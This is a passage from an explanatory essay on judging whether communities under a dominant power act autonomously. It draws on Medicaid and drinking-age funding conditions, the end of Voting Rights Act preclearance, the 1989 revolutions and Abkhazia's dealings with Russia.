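| What a state could lose under the original law | 5%, then 10%, of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
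| Share of a state's budget | Under 0.5% for South Dakota | Over 10% in a typical state |
| The Court's view | Pressure (1987) | Compulsion (2012) |
| What states did after the ruling | All had complied by July 1988 | 41 had adopted it by April 2025, and ten had not |

The split supports inferring freedom from diverse outcomes. States had different aims, and they made different choices once the Court removed the threat. All ten states that stayed out voted for Donald Trump in 2024, although so did 21 of the 41 that joined. But the contrast with the original law is partly hypothetical. The expansion was not due to begin until 2014, so nobody saw what all the states would have done under the full threat, though it is hard to believe that many would have given up a tenth of their budgets.

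The drinking age is a harder case for the inference, because the Court considered the states free to refuse, yet all of them complied. A state probably complies when it values the money it would lose more than the policy it would have to give up. Few state governments cared enough about selling beer to 19-year-olds to lose millions of dollars every year, but several cared enough about Medicaid to turn down a programme for which the federal government would pay at least 90 per cent of the cost. Quite mild pressure may therefore produce uniformity on a matter that people care little about.

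How much people give up in order to differ is better evidence of autonomy than how many of them differ. Ten states that forgo large sums of federal money are evidently able to refuse the federal government, but choosing their own state birds would show very little.

Diversity can also fall without any loss of freedom. Between 2014 and April 2025, the entropy of states' choices fell from almost 1 bit to 0.71 as more of them adopted the expansion, even though Congress had not restored the threat. Some of the change came from voters, though federal money still attracted states. Until 2026, states that newly expanded also received an extra temporary subsidy, according to Becker's *7 Medicaid expansion updates in 2026* (2026).

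South Dakota's voters approved the expansion in 2022. In November 2026 they voted on an amendment that would end it if the federal share of the cost fell below 90 per cent (South Dakota Secretary of State, *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet*, 2026), and rejected it (Wetsch, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*, 2026). The vote suggests that many of them wanted to keep the policy even if the inducement shrank, which the state's decision to join could not have shown.

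### Uniformity without an enforcer

Free communities may also make the same choice because they have the same preferences, as in case 3, or because they copy one another, respond to the same events or compete. Several of these causes influenced the drinking age before 1984.

After Prohibition ended in 1933, nearly all states set their drinking age at 21. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 of them lowered it, largely because the voting age had fallen, according to the FTC. Researchers then found that more teenagers were crashing their cars, and citizens' groups campaigned to restore the old limit. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* reports that 16 states raised their age between 1976 and 1983. Both shifts happened before Congress threatened to withhold any highway money. Someone who saw only the second shift might have wrongly suspected that an authority was forcing the states to act.

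Differences between states also created pressure to raise the drinking age. Teenagers drove to states with a lower age and crashed on the way home, so people called these state lines "blood borders". When one state raised its age, its teenagers had a reason to drink in neighbouring states that had not, which gave those states more drunk drivers and a stronger reason to raise theirs. By 1988 Wyoming was the only state where 19-year-olds could still drink legally, and its reputation as a "bloody border" was one of the reasons its legislators agreed to raise the age. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent* defended the federal condition on the ground that no state could solve this problem alone.

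Competition of this kind can restrict communities even without a higher authority. A town that wants to tax businesses heavily may keep its taxes low because firms would otherwise move to a neighboring town. An observer would be wrong to blame the enforcer for the town's narrower options.

The timing of changes can help separate these causes. Policies that spread from neighbour to neighbour suggest imitation or competition, while a rush of changes just before a penalty takes effect suggests pressure from above. If the changes began before the authority showed any interest, it probably did not start them. The exception is when people guessed what it wanted and acted early, which is another case of anticipated reaction.

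An authority can also make agreement more informative by reducing the penalty for refusal. Another highway funding condition in the U.S. Code requires states to suspend the driving licences of people convicted of drug offences. A state can keep the money without passing such a law if its governor certifies opposition to it and its legislature passes a resolution opposing it. Refusal still carries political risk, since few politicians want to look lenient on drugs. But a state that keeps the law under these terms is more likely to want it than one that would lose millions by repealing it.

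### Diversity that the authority arranges

If observers treat variety as a sign of freedom, a dominant authority has a reason to produce it. The Soviet Union promoted cultures that were, in Stalin's formula, "national in form, socialist in content". The state paid for schools, newspapers and theatres in dozens of languages, and its republics had their own flags and academies of science. But the Communist Party decided what the newspapers could print and what economic policy the republics would follow.

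Measuring diversity for all subjects together can mislead an observer. Suppose ten republics each use a different language but all follow the same economic plan. The entropy of their languages is 3.32 bits and the entropy of their economic policies is zero. If an observer treats each combination of language and plan as a separate outcome, the entropy is again 3.32 bits, which is higher than that of the ten communities with no enforcer. The observer should therefore measure diversity separately for each subject, and give most weight to subjects on which the authority has strong preferences.

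Even the Soviet republics' national forms depended on Moscow, which gave many languages Latin alphabets in the 1920s and replaced most of these with Cyrillic in the late 1930s. But these forms still had some value. Many people could send their children to school in their own language, and when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its fifteen republics became independent states with governments and borders already in place.

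Even diversity on the right subject does not show real autonomy if the authority decides which community gets which policy. An enforcer could make the ten communities exchange policies, so that those that wanted A got G, those that wanted G got A, and the other six swapped in pairs. Each policy would be as common as before, and the entropy would still be 2.92 bits, but no community would have the policy it wanted.

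## What people would do without the enforcer

To find out whether communities have the policies they want, an observer could ask what they would choose if the enforcer were absent or different. Most accusations that a government is a puppet rely on this kind of *counterfactual test*. Anyone who says that Japan controlled Manchukuo implies that Manchukuo's ministers would have acted differently without the Japanese army. But an enforcer can be absent in several ways, and the result depends on which one the observer imagines.

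### Three kinds of absence

If the enforcer vanished tomorrow and everyone learned of it at once, the threat would be gone, but people would still have the wishes, habits and institutions they have today.

The enforcer might instead have been gone for a generation, and everyone might know it. People would have had time to lose their fear, and their children would have grown up without its lessons and warnings.

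Or it might never have existed, in which case the communities would also have formed their wishes without it.

The table shows how many of the ten communities would choose differently if the enforcer vanished tomorrow or had never existed.

| | Vanishes tomorrow | Never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: only H barred | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2: five retreat out of fear | 5 | 5 |
| Case 3: six want D anyway | 0 | 0 |
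| Case 4: the enforcer shaped their wishes | 0 | 5 |

If the enforcer vanishes, all five frightened communities in case 2 leave D, including the one that wanted H. But removing the enforcer, like loosening its limits, does not distinguish case 3 from case 4, which differ only when we consider a history in which the enforcer never existed. The figure of five for case 4 assumes that, in such a history, its communities would have had the same tastes as the original ten, one of which wanted D from the start.

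If the enforcer had been gone for a generation, the result in case 4 would depend on how parents pass their wishes on to their children. An influence that worked through schools might fade in a few decades, or D might have become a tradition by then that continues without an enforcer.

Imagining that the enforcer never existed is the most revealing of these comparisons and the hardest to carry out, because other influences would have shaped people's wishes instead. For example, what Poles would have wanted in 1989 if the Soviet army had never come depends on what would have happened to the German army that was already there. The best substitute is usually a similar community that the enforcer did not control. West Germany is the obvious comparison for East Germany, but it had a powerful patron of its own.

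### When removal makes people less free

The counterfactual test can mislead because it equates the enforcer's absence with freedom, when the enforcer may be protecting weak communities from strong ones. Suppose policy H, which the enforcer bars in case 1, is to conquer one's neighbours. If the enforcer vanishes, the community that wanted H conquers three others and imposes its laws on them. All four communities have changed their policies, but only the conqueror did so because it became freer, while the other three changed because they lost freedom. An observer who only counted the changes would conclude that the enforcer had been holding back all four.

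In the *baseline problem*, the result of a comparison depends on what the observer compares the present with. The problem is practical as well as theoretical. As Moscow's control over the Soviet republics weakened in the late 1980s, Armenians and Azerbaijanis began to fight over Nagorno-Karabakh. The war that followed killed tens of thousands of people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes.

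One remedy is to compare the actual enforcer with one that everybody trusts to enforce its published rules and nothing else. Conquest would still be barred, but the communities in case 2 that gave up E, F and G out of fear would still return to them. The remedy works only if people agree on which rules are protective, which they often do not. A rule that restrains a government may protect the people it governs, so it can reduce the government's autonomy while increasing theirs.

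### The end of federal preclearance

The United States has had a rule of this kind. For decades, southern states used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from voting. In the spring of 1965, only 7 per cent of Mississippi's voting-age Black citizens were registered to vote, according to *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025). Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Section 5 required places with the worst records to get federal approval, or *preclearance*, before changing any voting rule. By 2013, Section 5 covered nine whole states, most of them in the South, and parts of six others.

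That June, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. Congress has not replaced the formula, so preclearance has almost entirely stopped. The ruling was a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that changed the enforcer's power over some governments but not others.

The record before the ruling was ambiguous. The Department of Justice had reviewed more than 556,000 proposed changes since 1965, but it objected to only 76 between 2000 and 2012. The states may have lost interest in discriminating, or they may have stopped proposing changes they knew the department would reject. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, compared ending preclearance to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that in 2012 Black turnout exceeded white turnout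 in five of the six states that the act originally covered. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, later said in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) that Barack Obama's candidacy was the likely reason.

To measure what the ruling changed, researchers need more than a comparison of the freed places before and after 2013, because other things changed in those years too. Nor can they simply compare the freed places with the rest of the country after 2013, because the two groups already differed. *Difference-in-differences* combines the two comparisons:

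effect = (change in the freed places) − (change elsewhere over the same years)

For example, the Brennan Center found that the gap between white and Black turnout widened by 11 percentage points between 2012 and 2022 in formerly covered counties, and by 6 points in similar counties elsewhere. The estimated effect of the ruling is therefore 5 points.

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. This is the *parallel trends* assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ruling, so researchers check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before it.

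Komisarchik and White first used the method to study what state governments did. They estimated that the ruling raised the share of formerly covered states with a voter photo identification law by 44 percentage points, relative to other states. Less than a day after the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce an identification law that federal reviewers had suspended. North Carolina soon passed a broad set of restrictions, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2016 because they targeted Black voters with "almost surgical precision".

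Like the agent in the earlier model that wanted 80, these states moved as soon as the enforcer's tolerance grew. Preclearance had constrained them, even though the department seldom used its veto in the final years.

The effects on local officials are less clear. After the ruling, formerly covered counties increased removals from their electoral registers by about 2.3 per cent of registered voters relative to other counties, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. They also had slightly more poll workers per voter, although critics of the ruling had feared there would be fewer.

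Two experiments that Komisarchik and White cite suggest a subtler effect. In 2012 researchers sent questions about voting to local officials under names associated with different ethnic groups. Officials discriminated in their replies, except in places subject to preclearance. When other researchers ran a similar experiment after the ruling, officials in the formerly covered places no longer differed from those elsewhere. Federal reviewers had never checked how officials answered such questions. If preclearance caused the difference, officials had been more careful than the rule required because they knew the federal government was watching.

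### Four estimates of the effect on turnout

Most research on the ruling concerns voters rather than governments. Komisarchik and White used registration records from 2008 to 2020 to calculate Black and white turnout in about 3,100 counties, roughly 900 of which had been subject to preclearance. They estimated that the ruling lowered Black turnout by 0.7 percentage points relative to white turnout, but the margin of error easily included zero. They also found no clear change in the number of voters with a Black representative in Congress.

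The Brennan Center used nearly a billion voting records from 2008 to 2022 to compare covered counties with uncovered ones, giving more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones. It found that the ruling had widened the racial turnout gap by about 2 points on average over the period. *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller, 2025) summarises the academic version of this research, which found that the gap grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar ones.

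Billings, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, compared turnout in city blocks and similar small areas with many Black residents to turnout in those with none, in covered and uncovered counties, before and after 2013. This method, a *triple difference*, adds a comparison between groups within each place, which removes the effect of anything that changed turnout equally throughout a county, such as a close local election. Cirillo and Milyo (2026), in *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference?*, also used a triple difference, with a national survey whose organisers check respondents' answers against voting records.

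| | Data | Years | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | Voting records by county, weighted by Black population | 2008–2020 | Relative Black turnout down 0.7 points, not statistically significant |
| Brennan Center | Voting records by county, with similar counties for comparison | 2008–2022 | White–Black gap 5 points wider by 2022 |
| Billings and colleagues | Registered voters by small area, in covered states and their neighbours | 2006–2018 | Relative turnout down about 1 point in areas with many Black residents |
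| Cirillo and Milyo | National survey with checked turnout | 2008–2024 | No evidence of harm to minority turnout or registration |

The triple difference does not explain why the results disagree. A racial gap is already a difference between two groups, so researchers who apply difference-in-differences to it are making a similar third comparison.

A more important reason is that the researchers weight counties differently. Suppose the gap widens by 4 points in nine rural counties with 1,000 Black citizens each, and stays the same in a tenth, urban county with 91,000. The gap has widened by 3.6 points in the average county, but by only 0.36 points for the average Black citizen. Komisarchik and White weight counties by their Black population, whereas Morris and Miller do not weight by population in their main estimates. When Morris and Miller used a specification close to Komisarchik and White's,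 they got similar results.

Komisarchik and White argue that weighting counties equally gives a voter in a small county more weight than a voter in a large one. They add that the data are least reliable where few Black people live, because researchers often have to infer a voter's race from surname and neighbourhood. Their argument is persuasive if the question is how much the ruling harmed Black voters as a whole. But each county has its own election office, so a researcher studying what officials do with new freedom has a reason to count every office once. Morris and Miller report weaker effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where local officials worked to keep voting accessible.

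The results also depend on the years studied. The Brennan Center found the largest effect in 2022, after Komisarchik and White's data end. But Cirillo and Milyo's data run to 2024 and show no harm, so the later elections cannot be the whole explanation. Their data come from a national survey, however, which includes few Black respondents from any one state and can easily miss a change of a point or two.

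Obama's candidacy complicates any estimate of the effect of ending preclearance. The formerly covered counties were on average 16.7 per cent Black, compared with 3.4 per cent elsewhere. Once Obama was no longer on the ballot, the racial gap would probably have grown faster in the covered counties even if preclearance had continued. The Brennan Center adjusted its comparison group for this reason, and its result depends on how well the adjustment worked.

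Billings and colleagues studied only people who were still registered in 2020, so they would have missed anyone officials had removed from the register and not restored. They found larger declines, of about 2 points, in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations.

A large effect on the average Black voter before 2020 looks unlikely, but a moderate effect in smaller counties is plausible. The Brennan Center found that the white–Black gap grew by an additional 1.8 points in counties where the federal government had formally objected to a proposed change before 2013. Preclearance is known to have blocked something those counties wanted, so removing it should have the largest effect there.

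### Why turnout is a poor measure of what governments chose

A state can use its new freedom to adopt a voter identification law that the federal government would have blocked, and impose a real burden on some citizens, with almost no effect on turnout. Few people lack identification, and many of those who do seldom voted anyway. Komisarchik and White cite a study in which at most 0.31 per cent of voters in Michigan and Florida had voted without identification.

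Turnout also depends on how people respond to a restrictive law. The law may anger people into voting, or lead campaigners to help them obtain the right documents. Komisarchik and White found only weak evidence that such countermobilisation hid the effects of the ruling, and Cirillo and Milyo found none. Still, because it can happen, an observer should look first at laws and administrative decisions, which governments control, and only then at turnout.

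A later ruling made the difference between the two much clearer. Section 2 had remained in force after 2013, and courts had interpreted it as sometimes requiring states to draw districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Section 2 had not required Louisiana to create a second majority-Black district, and that the state's map was unconstitutional.

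The Supreme Court left Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in place, but challengers must now show that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Karlan argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that Section 2 now prohibits only what the Constitution already did. NPR reported in *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) that the decision "all but guts" the act.

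Four southern states enacted new maps within five weeks. Florida's legislature, anticipating the ruling, had already convened a special session. Tennessee redrew the Memphis district, the state's only district where minorities were a majority. Louisiana passed a map that eliminated a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026), and Alabama followed in June.

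Tennessee's response is more revealing than Louisiana's, because Louisiana had to replace its map, while no court had ordered Tennessee to act. The ruling was not the only cause. States had been redrawing districts for party advantage since the summer of 2025, when President Trump urged Republican legislatures to do so, and California's Democrats had done the same in response. The southern legislators may have cared more about winning seats than about race. But the old interpretation of Section 2 had limited how they could pursue those seats, and they acted quickly when the limit was gone.

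Turnout did the opposite of what an observer might expect after such a change. *Turnout among Black voters surged in the Deep South*, by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris (2026), reports that in the November 2026 elections, ballots cast as a percentage of the 2024 number were about 8 points higher in majority-Black counties of the Deep South than in other counties there. *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (News From The States, 2026) reports that Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat from Alabama, won nearly 54 per cent of the vote in a district that Republicans had redrawn to defeat him.

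Wang (2026), in *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*, reports that the ruling had opened the way to a record fall in the number of Black members of Congress, but that a national swing to the Democrats held it off for now. Someone who looked only at turnout would have concluded that the states had done nothing to weaken Black voters' influence, even though the change was visible in the maps months earlier.

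### Eastern Europe in 1989

Preclearance restricted one area of law, but in Eastern Europe after the Second World War, the Soviet Union enforced an entire system of government. Its troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956. In 1968 they invaded Czechoslovakia to end a reform programme under the country's own communist leaders, and after that Moscow rarely needed to invade another country.

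In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that some Soviet troops would leave Eastern Europe. Several hundred thousand stayed in East Germany, but they remained in their barracks throughout 1989.

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poland | In June 1989 the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate and every seat open to it in the lower house. A non-communist became prime minister in August. |
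| Hungary | The party gave up its monopoly of power in October 1989 and lost a free election the following spring. |
| East Germany | Mass protests grew in October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The communists lost a free election in March 1990. |
| Bulgaria | Senior communists removed the country's leader on 10 November 1989. Their renamed party won a free election in June 1990. |
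| Czechoslovakia | Mass protests began on 17 November 1989. The dissident playwright Václav Havel became president on 29 December. |
| Romania | An uprising began in mid-December 1989, and soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu on 25 December. Former communists won the election in May 1990. |

The historian Timothy Garton Ash remarked at the time that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. The change sped up partly because nobody could be sure at first that Moscow meant what it said. The Poles took a risk by forming a government under a non-communist. When Moscow sent no tanks, people elsewhere had better evidence that the enforcer was gone.

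Communist parties still rule China, Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea. China's government relied on its own army rather than the Soviet one, and its soldiers killed protesters in Beijing on the same day as the first round of the Polish election. Albania's communists, who had broken with Moscow in 1961, held on until the early 1990s. Romania was an intermediate case. It had no Soviet garrison, and Ceaușescu relied on a feared security service. His regime fell only after its own army changed sides, and more than 1,000 people died.

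The contrast suggests that Soviet power kept the Polish, Hungarian, East German and Czechoslovak communists in office, while other communist governments had enforcers of their own. An outsider could have suspected this in 1988 but would have found it hard to prove. The Bulgarian and Romanian elections suggest that not everyone had secretly opposed the old order. Some voters trusted the former communists, although the opposition in both countries was also new and poorly organised.

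### Hidden preferences

Hardly anyone had predicted these revolutions. In *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) explained why. Under a repressive government, people often express views in public that they do not hold in private, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Havel had described a greengrocer who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in the shop window to avoid trouble, not out of conviction. Each such display makes the government look more popular, so other people who dislike it think they are alone.

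In Kuran's model, everyone has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join in. Suppose that ten people have these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 protests regardless of what anyone else does. That makes 10 per cent, which is not enough for anybody else, so the protest stays at one person. Now suppose that something lowers one of the thresholds of 20 to 10:

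0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The second person joins, which raises the protesters to 20 per cent of the group and brings in a third. The third raises them to 30 per cent and brings in a fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The two societies are almost identical, and before the protest spreads they look exactly the same from outside.

Gorbachev's policy probably lowered many people's thresholds for protesting at once by making repression less likely. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989 and more than 100,000 a week later. The participants were as surprised as the experts. In a survey Kuran cites, taken four months after the Wall opened, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

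The model complicates the result for case 2. If each frightened community waits for another to leave D first, all five might stay in D after the enforcer has gone. An observer who looked too soon would wrongly conclude that they had liked D all along. If one bold community adopted E and went unpunished, the others could follow while the enforcer was still in place.

Kuran also warned that falsification continues after the old government falls. Once the communists had lost power, their former supporters had good reason to claim they had always opposed communist rule. People's later accounts of what they wanted may therefore exaggerate how much the enforcer suppressed. Secret ballots are better evidence, as are letters and diaries from the time. Even honest answers in 1990 would have reflected only what East Germans wanted by then, and decades of communist rule had changed what some of them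 wanted.

### Why removal usually comes too late

Removing an enforcer can show that people obeyed it out of fear, and sometimes which policies they had given up. But this test doesn't help people while the enforcer is still in place. Texas showed what it would do without preclearance only after 38 years of federal supervision, and Poles had to wait more than four decades.

The people who most want to run the test seldom have the power to do it. The test also endangers anyone the enforcer protects. Congress could have suspended preclearance for a few elections to see what the states would do, but Black voters would have been harmed if the states had discriminated against them. If an enforcer governed the whole world, removing it everywhere would leave no unaffected communities for comparison.

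An enforcer could offer to step back for a trial period, but people who expect it to return have little reason to behave as if it were gone. In 1956 and 1957, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong encouraged citizens to criticise the Communist Party in the Hundred Flowers Campaign. Many hesitated at first, but criticism poured out for several weeks in the spring of 1957. In response, the party branded more than half a million people "rightists", and many of them lost their jobs or were sent to labour camps. Some people had kept quiet that spring because they guessed that the trial would end, so their silence did not show that they were content with the party.

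## When client states defy their patrons

An observer can sometimes identify real autonomy while the enforcer is still present. If a weaker party acts against a wish the stronger one has made known, and the act stands, the weaker party had enough autonomy for at least that act. Baja California's voters passed this *defiance test* in 1989, when they elected a governor from outside Mexico's ruling party.

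Much of the best evidence comes from de facto states, which govern themselves but which few or no other states recognise. Nearly all survive as the client of a stronger patron state, which gives them money and military protection. Many have defied their patrons at some point, though outsiders often call them puppets.

### What defiance adds

A client's dependence shows that its patron could punish it, but not that the client obeys. Agreement between them doesn't show obedience either, because a client that shares its patron's views would make the same choices as one that obeys.

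The earlier model shows why defiance is better evidence of autonomy than compliance. Suppose an enforcer most wants a policy of 40. If an agent chooses 40, the enforcer's tolerance could be anything from zero upwards. If the agent chooses 55 and the enforcer lets the policy stand, the tolerance must be at least 15. To work this out, an observer needs to know what the enforcer wants, but not what the agent wanted, which is usually the hardest thing to discover. The result is only a minimum and applies only to the matter in dispute, and the agent may still have wanted 80 and settled for 55.

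*‘No longer what you used to be’* (Caspersen and Gueudet, 2024) cites a similar argument by the political scientist David Lake that a patron's control in an informal hierarchy becomes visible only when the client tests it.

### Abkhazia and Russia

Abkhazia, a territory of about 250,000 people on the Black Sea coast, broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992 and 1993. Russia recognised its independence in 2008 and has since paid for much of its budget, stationed troops there and helped to guard its borders. No other power wants to take over as patron, so Abkhazia cannot threaten to change sides the way clients could during the Cold War.

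In Abkhazia's 2004 presidential election, Russia favoured Raul Khajimba, the outgoing president's chosen successor, but Sergei Bagapsh narrowly beat him. Khajimba refused to concede, with Russian backing, and thousands of Bagapsh's supporters protested. A last-minute compromise made Bagapsh president and Khajimba vice-president, so the voters who had rejected Russia's candidate mostly prevailed. But Russia was not yet fully Abkhazia's patron. It had joined an embargo against the territory in 1996 and did not formally leave it until 2008, so it had less support to withdraw in 2004 than it would have later.

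The 2014 treaty is a better test, because by then Russia was indispensable to Abkhazia. In October Russia presented a draft that Abkhazian officials had no part in writing. The Abkhazian press published it, members of parliament attacked it, and the government wrote its own draft. The text both sides signed in November was much closer to the Abkhazian draft.

| | Russian draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
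| Title | On Alliance and Integration | On Alliance and Strategic Partnership |
| The word "integration" | Appears many times | Does not appear |
| Defence | A common infrastructure under Russian command | No such infrastructure |
| Citizenship | Each side makes its citizenship easier to obtain | Only Russia does so |

Negotiators often begin by asking for more than they expect to get, so the gap between the two texts may exaggerate what Russia gave up. Russia also got much of what it wanted. *Russian patronage over Abkhazia and South Ossetia* (Gerrits and Bader, 2016) reports that the treaty provides for a coordinated foreign policy and a single space of defence and security.

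A comparison with South Ossetia, Russia's other client in Georgia, is more convincing. South Ossetia signed a similar treaty a few months later, and "integration" stayed in the title because South Ossetians wanted integration. Both clients had the same patron, and South Ossetia was even more dependent on it, so the difference in wording probably reflects what each client wanted.

The Russian draft did not demand that Russians be able to buy homes in Abkhazia, and it avoided the word "association", apparently because its drafters expected Abkhazians to object. Here the stronger party adjusted to the weaker one's likely reaction. Comparing only the two texts would not reveal this influence.

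The treaty gave the two governments a year to set up a joint centre to fight crime. Russia proposed a staff of 400. Many Abkhazians thought this would amount to merging the two interior ministries, and their negotiators held out until May 2017, when Russia accepted a staff of 40. The Abkhazian journalist Izida Chania called the resulting centre meaningless.

Abkhazia won the dispute over the centre, but Russia had other ways to influence its police. Later in 2017, after attacks on Russian tourists and strong pressure from Moscow, Garri Arshba became Abkhazia's interior minister. Arshba was a local man who had made his career in Russia and was working for the Russian interior ministry when he was appointed, according to *Does recognition matter?* (2024), a comparison of seven de facto states.

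The longest-running dispute is about housing. Abkhazians can buy homes in Russia, but Russians cannot buy them in Abkhazia. The war left a severe housing shortage, and many Abkhazians fear that wealthy Russians would drive up prices. They also fear becoming a small minority again. About half of the Abkhazian population fled or was deported after revolts against the Russian Empire in the nineteenth century, and by the end of the Soviet period ethnic Abkhazians made up less than 18 per cent of the territory's population.

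President Bagapsh promised to open the market in 2010, but the opposition defeated the plan. Russia's ambassador said that during the 2014 election campaign most candidates privately favoured opening it but signed a public pledge not to. Khajimba won, and a draft law appeared within weeks but then stalled.

The ban hurts Abkhazians as well as Russians. About a third of Abkhazians live below the official poverty line, and many acknowledge that keeping buyers out slows the economy. Like the states that turned down money for Medicaid, they accept an economic loss, which suggests that they care about the policy. For years, however, Russia mostly complained about the ban and did little to punish Abkhazia for it.

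### Russia's response since 2022

Russia began to press harder in a dispute over a government holiday estate, or *state dacha*, at Pitsunda on the coast. In January 2022 the Abkhazian opposition discovered that President Aslan Bzhania's government had agreed to transfer the estate to Russia. Bzhania later revealed that Vladimir Putin had personally asked for it. *'Annexation': Georgia Balks At Handover Of Abkhazia Land To Russia* quotes Bzhania's defence of the deal: "can we continue to exist without Russia's support?" After almost two years of argument, parliament ratified the transfer early one morning in December 2023, before the demonstrators outside realised what was happening.

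In 2024 the opposition had more success. That July, parliament rejected a bill that would have allowed the development of 100,000 apartments. According to the De Facto States Research Unit at the University of Tartu in Estonia, the bill classed the apartments as commercial property to get around the ban on selling homes to foreigners. In September parliament voted down a bill to ease investment by Russian companies.

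*The 2025 presidential elections in Abkhazia*, by the political scientist Pål Kolstø for the De Facto States Research Unit, describes what followed. Russia stopped paying salary supplements to Abkhazian teachers and doctors. When the government tried again with an investment agreement, protesters stormed the parliament building on 15 November and occupied it for four days, until Bzhania resigned. Russia later revoked the citizenship of two opposition leaders, so they could not travel outside Abkhazia. Parliament rejected the agreement in early December. When low water then shut down Abkhazia's main power station, Russia did not supply the extra electricity Abkhazia needed. Homes had power for only two hours a day, and many people took this as punishment for the rejection.

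The strongest evidence of autonomy in the dispute is that Abkhazia kept resisting Russia's wishes after Russia had made them clear and punished it for resisting.

In the presidential election that followed in February and March 2025, Russia openly supported Badra Gunba, Bzhania's former vice-president. Gunba met Russia's finance and foreign ministers in Moscow and promised to push for the investment agreement. In return, Russia announced it would resume the salary supplements and restore the electricity supply. Gunba won the second round with 55 per cent of the vote, against 42 per cent for Adgur Ardzinba, who had helped lead the storming of parliament.

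The result is hard to interpret because some voters may have preferred Gunba, while others may have feared another winter without heating. Even the opposition accepted that the result reflected the votes cast, but that does not show how people would have voted without the pressure. The choice was also narrow. Ardzinba opposed the investment agreement but still promised close ties with Moscow, according to *Kremlin-Favored Candidate Faces Runoff in Georgia's Abkhazia*.

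Resistance continued after the election. In November 2025, shortly before local elections, activists led by the opposition MP Kan Kvarchia confronted three Russian political consultants at their office and handed them to Abkhazia's security service. Eurasia Digest's *Abkakhzia Expels Russian Political Technologists* reports that a pro-government group had invited the consultants, and that Abkhazian sources linked their visit to Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who oversees the territory. Abkhazia expelled the consultants, but JAMnews' *Russian court sentences Abkhaz MP Kan Kvarchia to 10.5 years in absentia* notes that no investigation followed.

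A Sochi court sentenced Abkhaz parliament member Kan Kvarchia in absentia for armed robbery in June 2026. Two months earlier, an Abkhazian parliamentary committee had declined to support lifting his immunity, according to Caucasian Knot's *A Sochi court convicted Abkhaz parliament member Kan Kvarchia in absentia* (2026). In July, the Abkhazian parliament adopted a bill that would make it a crime for foreigners to take part in election campaigns. *Occupied Abkhazia Introduces Criminal Liability for Foreign Interference in the Electoral Process* (2026), from the Georgian research institute DRI, links the bill directly to the consultants affair. DRI also reports that Moscow is still lobbying for the apartments law.

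Russia has tightened its supervision. Vartanyan (2026), in *With Abkhazia and South Ossetia, Russia Holds a Poisoned Chalice*, writes that Moscow sent a new ambassador to Abkhazia and "effectively installed a new leader" in South Ossetia. Both men are close to Kiriyenko.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers have tried to measure a patron's dominance over its client without waiting for the two to clash. Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) uses four indicators. A state ranks high on security hierarchy if it hosts many of the dominant state's troops relative to its population and has few allies that the dominant state does not share. It ranks high on economic hierarchy if it pegs its currency to the dominant state's or adopts that currency, and trades far more with that state than with other great powers.

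Lake developed the indicators for recognised states, but Abkhazia would clearly rank high on all four. In 2013 Russia had about 3,500 soldiers there, or one for every 70 residents, as well as 1,500 border guards and security officers. Abkhazia has no military ally outside Russia's circle and uses the rouble. In 2011 Russia supplied 64 per cent of its imports and bought 71 per cent of its exports.

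Estimates of Russia's share of the budget vary with the year and what they include. Gerrits and Bader put direct aid at 60 per cent of the budget in 2009 and 22 per cent in 2012. Kolstø puts Russia's contribution at up to half. In May 2026 Gunba said more than 61 per cent of revenue was now domestic, according to OC Media's *Gunba focuses on economy and Russian relations in first major press conference* (2026). But he also valued Russia's help with energy at more than 2 billion roubles, about 9 per cent of the year's revenue. The ban on selling homes to Russians survived all these changes, so a researcher could not have predicted it from the aid figures.

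*From Nagorno-Karabakh to Taiwan* (2024) introduces a broader tool for measuring the military, political, societal and cultural ties between six de facto states and their patrons. The six are Abkhazia, Kosovo, Nagorno-Karabakh, Northern Cyprus, Taiwan and Transnistria, a strip of Moldova that depends on Russia. Some of the data are uncertain because patrons and clients both have reasons to hide how much money passes between them. The financial measure also excludes payments made directly to individuals, such as the pensions Russia pays most retired Abkhazians.

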